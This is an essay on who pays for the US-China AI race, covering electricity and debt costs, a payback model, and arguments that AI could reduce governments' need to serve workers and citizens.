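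American households are already paying some of the cost of competing in AI through their electricity bills. The average household price is forecast to rise from 17.2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2025 to 18.2 cents in 2026, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos batirá en 2026 su tercer récord seguido de consumo* (2026). This would add $100 a year to the bill of a home that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours. Data centres appear to account for only a small part of what people pay. EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026) reports a working paper's estimate that they raised household rates by 2.1 per cent, or a little under $40 a year for the same home, though people who live near many data centres may pay much more.

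The war on Iran has hurt American households more visibly, adding more to their petrol costs than competition in AI has added to their electricity bills. In late October petrol cost 42 per cent more because of the war, and prices in general had risen by 3.6 per cent in a year, according to Daily Sabah's *US economy grows at 3.4% in Q3, beating estimates* (2026).

### Who is paying, and why

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle account for most of the American spending. Together they invested about $97 billion in 2020 and over $400 billion in 2025, and they are projected to invest $800 billion or more in 2026. The Pentagon's 2024 request for AI was less than 0.5 per cent of what these companies invested in 2025.

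The companies are investing because they expect to profit and are afraid of losing customers to each other. The Bennett School calls this close to a zero-sum fight for market share, and says people wrongly assume that countries are in the same position.

Rivalry between governments probably raises the total somewhat, because opponents of rules that might slow construction can cite China. But politicians can still slow construction when they want to. On 3 August the governor of Texas announced a pause in the development of new data centres, and the federal energy statistics agency cut its forecast for the growth of Texas's electricity demand in 2027 from 14 to 6 per cent. A governor is not responsible for national defence, so this is only modest evidence about what the federal government would do. Still, a federal government that had no choice about competing would presumably have tried to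 stop the pause.

The companies' shareholders have paid for most of the boom so far, but the companies are borrowing more because in 2026 the five companies' investment is set, for the first time, to exceed the cash their businesses bring in. Goldman Sachs expects the large cloud companies to issue $420 billion of debt in 2027. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that separate companies set up to own the data centres hold much of the new debt, which makes it hard to see who would lose money if demand for AI was lower than expected. Some of the losers would probably be ordinary people whose pension funds had lent the money.

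The state has a much larger role in China. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2025 that Chinese industrial policy costs about 4 per cent of national income a year in subsidies, tax breaks, and cheap credit and land. The estimate covers cars, ships and solar panels as well as chips and AI. Chinese households consume only about 40 per cent of national income, and Asianet Newsable's *Goldman Sachs Projects Steady Global Economic Growth for Year 2027* reports that their weak spending is still holding the economy back.

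If the Chinese government gave households the 0.4 per cent that goes into data centres, their consumption would rise by about 1 per cent. If it gave them everything it spends on industrial policy, their consumption would rise by about 10 per cent. This is a real sacrifice, and the government has had a strong security reason to make part of it since the United States restricted chip exports. But Chinese households consumed an unusually small share of national income long before the AI boom. Many save heavily because pensions and health insurance are limited, and the government has long favoured industry over consumers. Competition with the United States gives the government another reason to continue a policy it had already chosen for itself.

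### What AI has added so far

AI that makes a country richer may also make it stronger. In *AI Race*, Prasad and Welch point out that America's large civilian car industry helped it to build tanks and aircraft in the Second World War, when the country produced two-thirds of everything the Allies needed to fight. They want the United States to stay ahead in AI partly because a gap in economic growth compounds over time. On that view, a government that neglects ordinary prosperity to compete may end up weaker.

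The American economy grew quickly in the third quarter of 2026, at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). Officials raised the figure from a first estimate of 3.4 per cent, partly because they had revised their figures for software prices, so it could change again.

Fast growth during a construction boom is weak evidence that AI is useful, because a new data centre counts towards national output even if nobody ever finds a good use for it. Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to add 0.6 percentage points to American growth in 2027, or 0.2 points excluding chips, which the official investment figures undercount. The contribution is small relative to the spending because the United States imports most of the equipment, and imports don't count as American output.

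Productivity, or output per hour of work, is a better guide. If AI were already making most workers much more productive, productivity should be rising unusually fast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that it grew 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter, at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years. AI may have helped sustain that growth, but there is no sign yet of a surge.

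Profits are also hard to interpret. UA.News' *Labor's share of US economic output falls to record 52.8%* (2026) reports that the 500 largest American companies made a record $2.1 trillion in 2025. That total includes the profits of oil companies and banks, and a chipmaker's profit is partly a cost to the companies that buy its chips. The Bennett School concluded in July that AI's benefits for both economic growth and its distribution remained unproven. It also noted that electricity took decades to raise productivity measurably, so slow gains now would not rule out large ones later.

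### How long a sacrifice takes to pay for itself

Suppose a country has an income of 100 a year, which would stay the same without AI. It starts spending 2 a year on AI and pays for this entirely by consuming less. From the second year on, AI raises its income by another 0.5 each year. The country therefore consumes 98 in the first year, 98.5 in the second and 100 in the fifth. People are then as well off as they would have been without AI, but they have gone without a total of 5. They make up that loss over the next four years, when they consume 100.5, 101, 101.5 and 102.

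| Income gained each year | Consumption is back to 100 in | Earlier losses are made up by the end of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
| 0.5 | Year 5 | Year 9 |
| 0.2 | Year 11 | Year 21 |
| 0.1 | Year 21 | Year 41 |
| 0 | Never | Never |

A warhead belongs in the bottom row because safety is its only benefit, though that may make it worth having. AI could belong in any row, so competing in it could mean slightly lower consumption for a few years or for most of a working life.

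Doubling the spending to 4 a year, close to Goldman's forecast for the end of 2027, roughly doubles the wait. With a gain of 0.5 a year, consumption returns to 100 in year 9, and people make up their losses by the end of year 17. The gains also have to last long enough. If they stopped after the fourth year while the country still had to spend 2 a year replacing worn-out chips, consumption would stay at 99.5.

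Goldman's analysts think AI could raise productivity by 15 per cent while companies are adopting it. If that took ten years and income rose in step, income would grow each year by about 1.5 per cent of its starting level, and the country would have recovered the full cost by the end of year 4. A government that expected this would have reason to invest even without a foreign rival. Rivalry therefore costs a country only the extra spending it causes, for example on a data centre built too early and at too high a price because China is building one.

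The same analysts expect the change to displace 6 to 7 per cent of jobs. Average living standards can rise while millions of people lose their income, so the effect of competing in AI also depends on who gets the gains.

### When rulers needed their people

Competition has sometimes made rulers treat ordinary people better. Grossman and Mendoza (2001), in *Butter and Guns*, explain why with a model of two rulers who share a fixed amount of land and a fixed population. People can farm for whichever ruler offers them more. Each ruler's harvest is

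Y = N^α × L^(1−α)

where N is the number of farmers, L is the amount of land and α measures how much the harvest depends on labour. A ruler keeps hiring until one more farmer would add no more to the harvest than the farmer costs. Because the rulers bid against each other, farmers end up with a share α of everything they grow.

If the rulers also fight over the land, and each gets a share in proportion to military strength, the effect on the people depends on what that strength consists of. With α at 0.6 and a peacetime harvest of 100, the model gives these results.

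| | Total harvest | People's income | Rulers' income | Spent on weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fighting over land | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Fighting with bought weapons | 100 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Fighting with soldiers | 84 | 67 | 17 | 0 |

If the rulers buy weapons, they pay the whole cost and the people's living standards do not change. If they need soldiers, a quarter of the population joins the armies, farmers become scarce, and both rulers have to pay everyone more. The people gain 12 per cent, even though the total harvest shrinks. This assumes that the fighting does little damage. If it destroyed more than about 11 per cent of the harvest, the people would be worse off than in peacetime.

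In Grossman and Mendoza's model, military competition can cost a country a lot and still raise its people's incomes, because the model separates rulers from subjects. The contest model behind the estimates of military burdens treats each state as a single person, so it has no such effect.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that people can freely change rulers. One of the paper's examples is Peru, where the government improved conditions for peasants to win them back from the Shining Path guerrillas. Peasants in a civil war can change sides without leaving home, but changing countries is much harder, and a government can make it harder still. In 1961, after millions of its people had left for the West, East Germany built the Berlin Wall, which cost less than raising wages to West German levels.

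Conscription gave people a different kind of bargaining power. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied taxes in 20 countries over two centuries and found that governments taxed the rich most heavily when they had called up mass armies. The top rate of American income tax rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918. Countries that stayed out of the First World War raised their top rates much less. Scheve and Stasavage think the main reason was fairness. People argued that if the state could conscript the sons of the poor, it should also tax the rich heavily, especially those profiting from the war.

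They doubt that this will happen again, because missiles and precision weapons have made mass armies less useful. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and top tax rates in rich countries have fallen considerably since the 1970s. But in most of these countries, social spending takes a larger share of national income now than it did in 1980, so governments must have had reasons besides the need for soldiers to look after their people.

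### If machines replace workers and soldiers

In Grossman and Mendoza's model, AI could weaken ordinary people's position in both fighting and farming. If drones replaced soldiers, rulers would again fight with bought weapons, and people's income would drop from 67 to 60. If AI also did much of the farming, α would fall. At an α of 0.3, people would get only 30 of every 100, so the harvest would have to double for them to be as well off as in peacetime.

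Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a broader version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They say that governments have served their people fairly well partly because they needed those people to work, pay taxes and fight. An economy that needed educated workers gave governments a reason to build schools. Even dictators need human police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI does these jobs, a government can fund itself by taxing AI companies and rely on machines that follow orders. Elections might continue, but politicians would have less reason to care what voters wanted.

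Nobody would have to plan this. Each government would adopt AI because it worked better and because rivals were adopting it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore see geopolitical competition as one of the forces that make the process hard to stop. In the milder of the two outcomes they distinguish, people keep a comfortable income from investments or government payments but lose their influence. In the other, people can no longer afford necessities because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

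*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI to oil. States funded by oil often neglect their people because they don't need to tax them. Between 1995 and 2014, Equatorial Guinea and Oman each had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109, and a small circle around the president kept most of the money.

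The comparison supports the warning about oil, but it also shows that rulers with the same income can behave very differently. Drago and Laine agree with the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that Oman's rulers spent money on their people because they feared a revolt. Drago and Laine think AI surveillance and cheap drones would make revolts easier to prevent, so a future Oman might behave more like Equatorial Guinea.

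The Intelligence Curse connects this with rivalry between states by drawing on *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues. In that paper, as in Dafoe's account of competition as a filter, states have to organise themselves in ways that let them keep up with rivals, and new technology changes which forms of organisation succeed. Bronze was scarce and favoured small groups of warriors in chariots, whereas iron was common enough to equip large armies, and inequality fell. For the past two centuries the strongest states have needed educated and fairly free people, but a technology that made such people unnecessary could reverse this.

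The most serious version of the claim that competition forces states to sacrifice living standards is that governments would lose their main reason for letting most people share in growth. That would be worse than giving up consumption for a few years in return for later growth.

### Whether people need to work to have power

Drago and Laine say a state that taxed AI companies to pay everyone a basic income could fall behind states that didn't, but this step is much weaker than the rest of their argument. The state would have less money left for chips or weapons. If it gave a fifth of its income to its people, it would have to be 25 per cent richer than a rival that gave nothing to have the same amount left over. But many European countries already spend about a fifth of their income or more on social programmes, and they have not been conquered as a result. Such payments would be dangerous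 mainly if a small lead in AI compounded, as it did in most runs of the RAND model that included an intelligence explosion, or if a state had no other way to protect itself.

People can also keep their influence without working. Pensioners, for example, do little paid work and no military service, yet pensions are the largest social programme in most rich countries. Politicians who try to cut them often face a backlash, because pensioners vote in large numbers and younger people expect to become pensioners.

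A government can also support living standards with income from assets it owns. Norway has put its oil income into a fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen, according to The Intelligence Curse. Spending 3 per cent of the fund each year would give every citizen about $9,000 without requiring anything in return. A country that owned a large share of its AI companies could do the same.

Kulveit and colleagues list ownership and redistribution among the ways people might benefit from AI, but worry about whether such arrangements would last. A vote matters only if officials, judges and soldiers act on the result, and today those are people who can refuse to help a government that ignores an election. If machines did their jobs, voters might have nobody to enforce the result. Likewise, shares in an AI company are worth something only as long as a court will protect them.

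So votes and property do not depend on most people having jobs, though they may depend on humans holding certain positions. A country could require humans to command its police and army even if AI did everything else. This rule would make the country slightly less efficient, and a government under strong military pressure might be tempted to drop it. But the loss of efficiency would be far smaller than if the whole economy were kept dependent on human labour.

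Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like *Gradual Disempowerment* describe a society sliding towards disaster with hardly anyone resisting. People who expect to lose their jobs form unions, vote for new parties or riot, and this can change how a technology spreads. The pause in Texas suggests that politicians are already willing to obstruct AI companies. Resistance does not always succeed, though, and it is easier in a democracy than in a country where the police already read everyone's messages. Jedlička expects the conflict itself could be very disruptive.

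Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and a study cited by Drago and Laine found that countries that were already fairly democratic avoided the political damage oil did elsewhere. This is encouraging for Norway, Germany and Japan, but much less so for Russia or North Korea, whose people already have little political say.

Countries without leading AI companies could also lose income to countries that have them. If American AI replaced office workers in São Paulo, much of the profit would go to California, where Brazil's government would struggle to tax it. Brazil could buy shares in the companies or tax their sales in Brazil, but Washington might retaliate against the tax. Falling behind in AI could therefore lower living standards as well as weaken a state, which gives middle powers an economic reason to compete.

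### Labour's shrinking share

In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of all income earned in the United States. If that continues, 2026 will be the first year since 1929 in which workers have received less than half, according to Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026). This is roughly what one would expect if AI were starting to reduce the need for workers.

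But US workers' share of GDP has been falling for a long time. It was about 58 per cent in 1970, and most of the decline happened before ChatGPT was released. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) mentions weaker unions and the movement of factory jobs abroad, and describes AI only as a potential recent cause. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which measures labour's share differently, put it at 52.9 per cent in the second quarter, so one measure's drop below half has no special importance.

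American income per person, after inflation, has more than doubled since 1970, so 49.6 per cent of it now buys much more than 58 per cent did then. The short run is less reassuring, since average weekly earnings barely kept up with prices in the first half of 2026. The 49.6 per cent figure also leaves out pensions, government benefits and income from shares, which people would have to live on if they lost their jobs to AI.

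Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 taxes on company profits provided 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average rich country. Saudi Arabia gets about 75 per cent of its revenue from oil. If American or European governments came to depend on AI companies to a similar extent, they could neglect workers in a way they cannot today.
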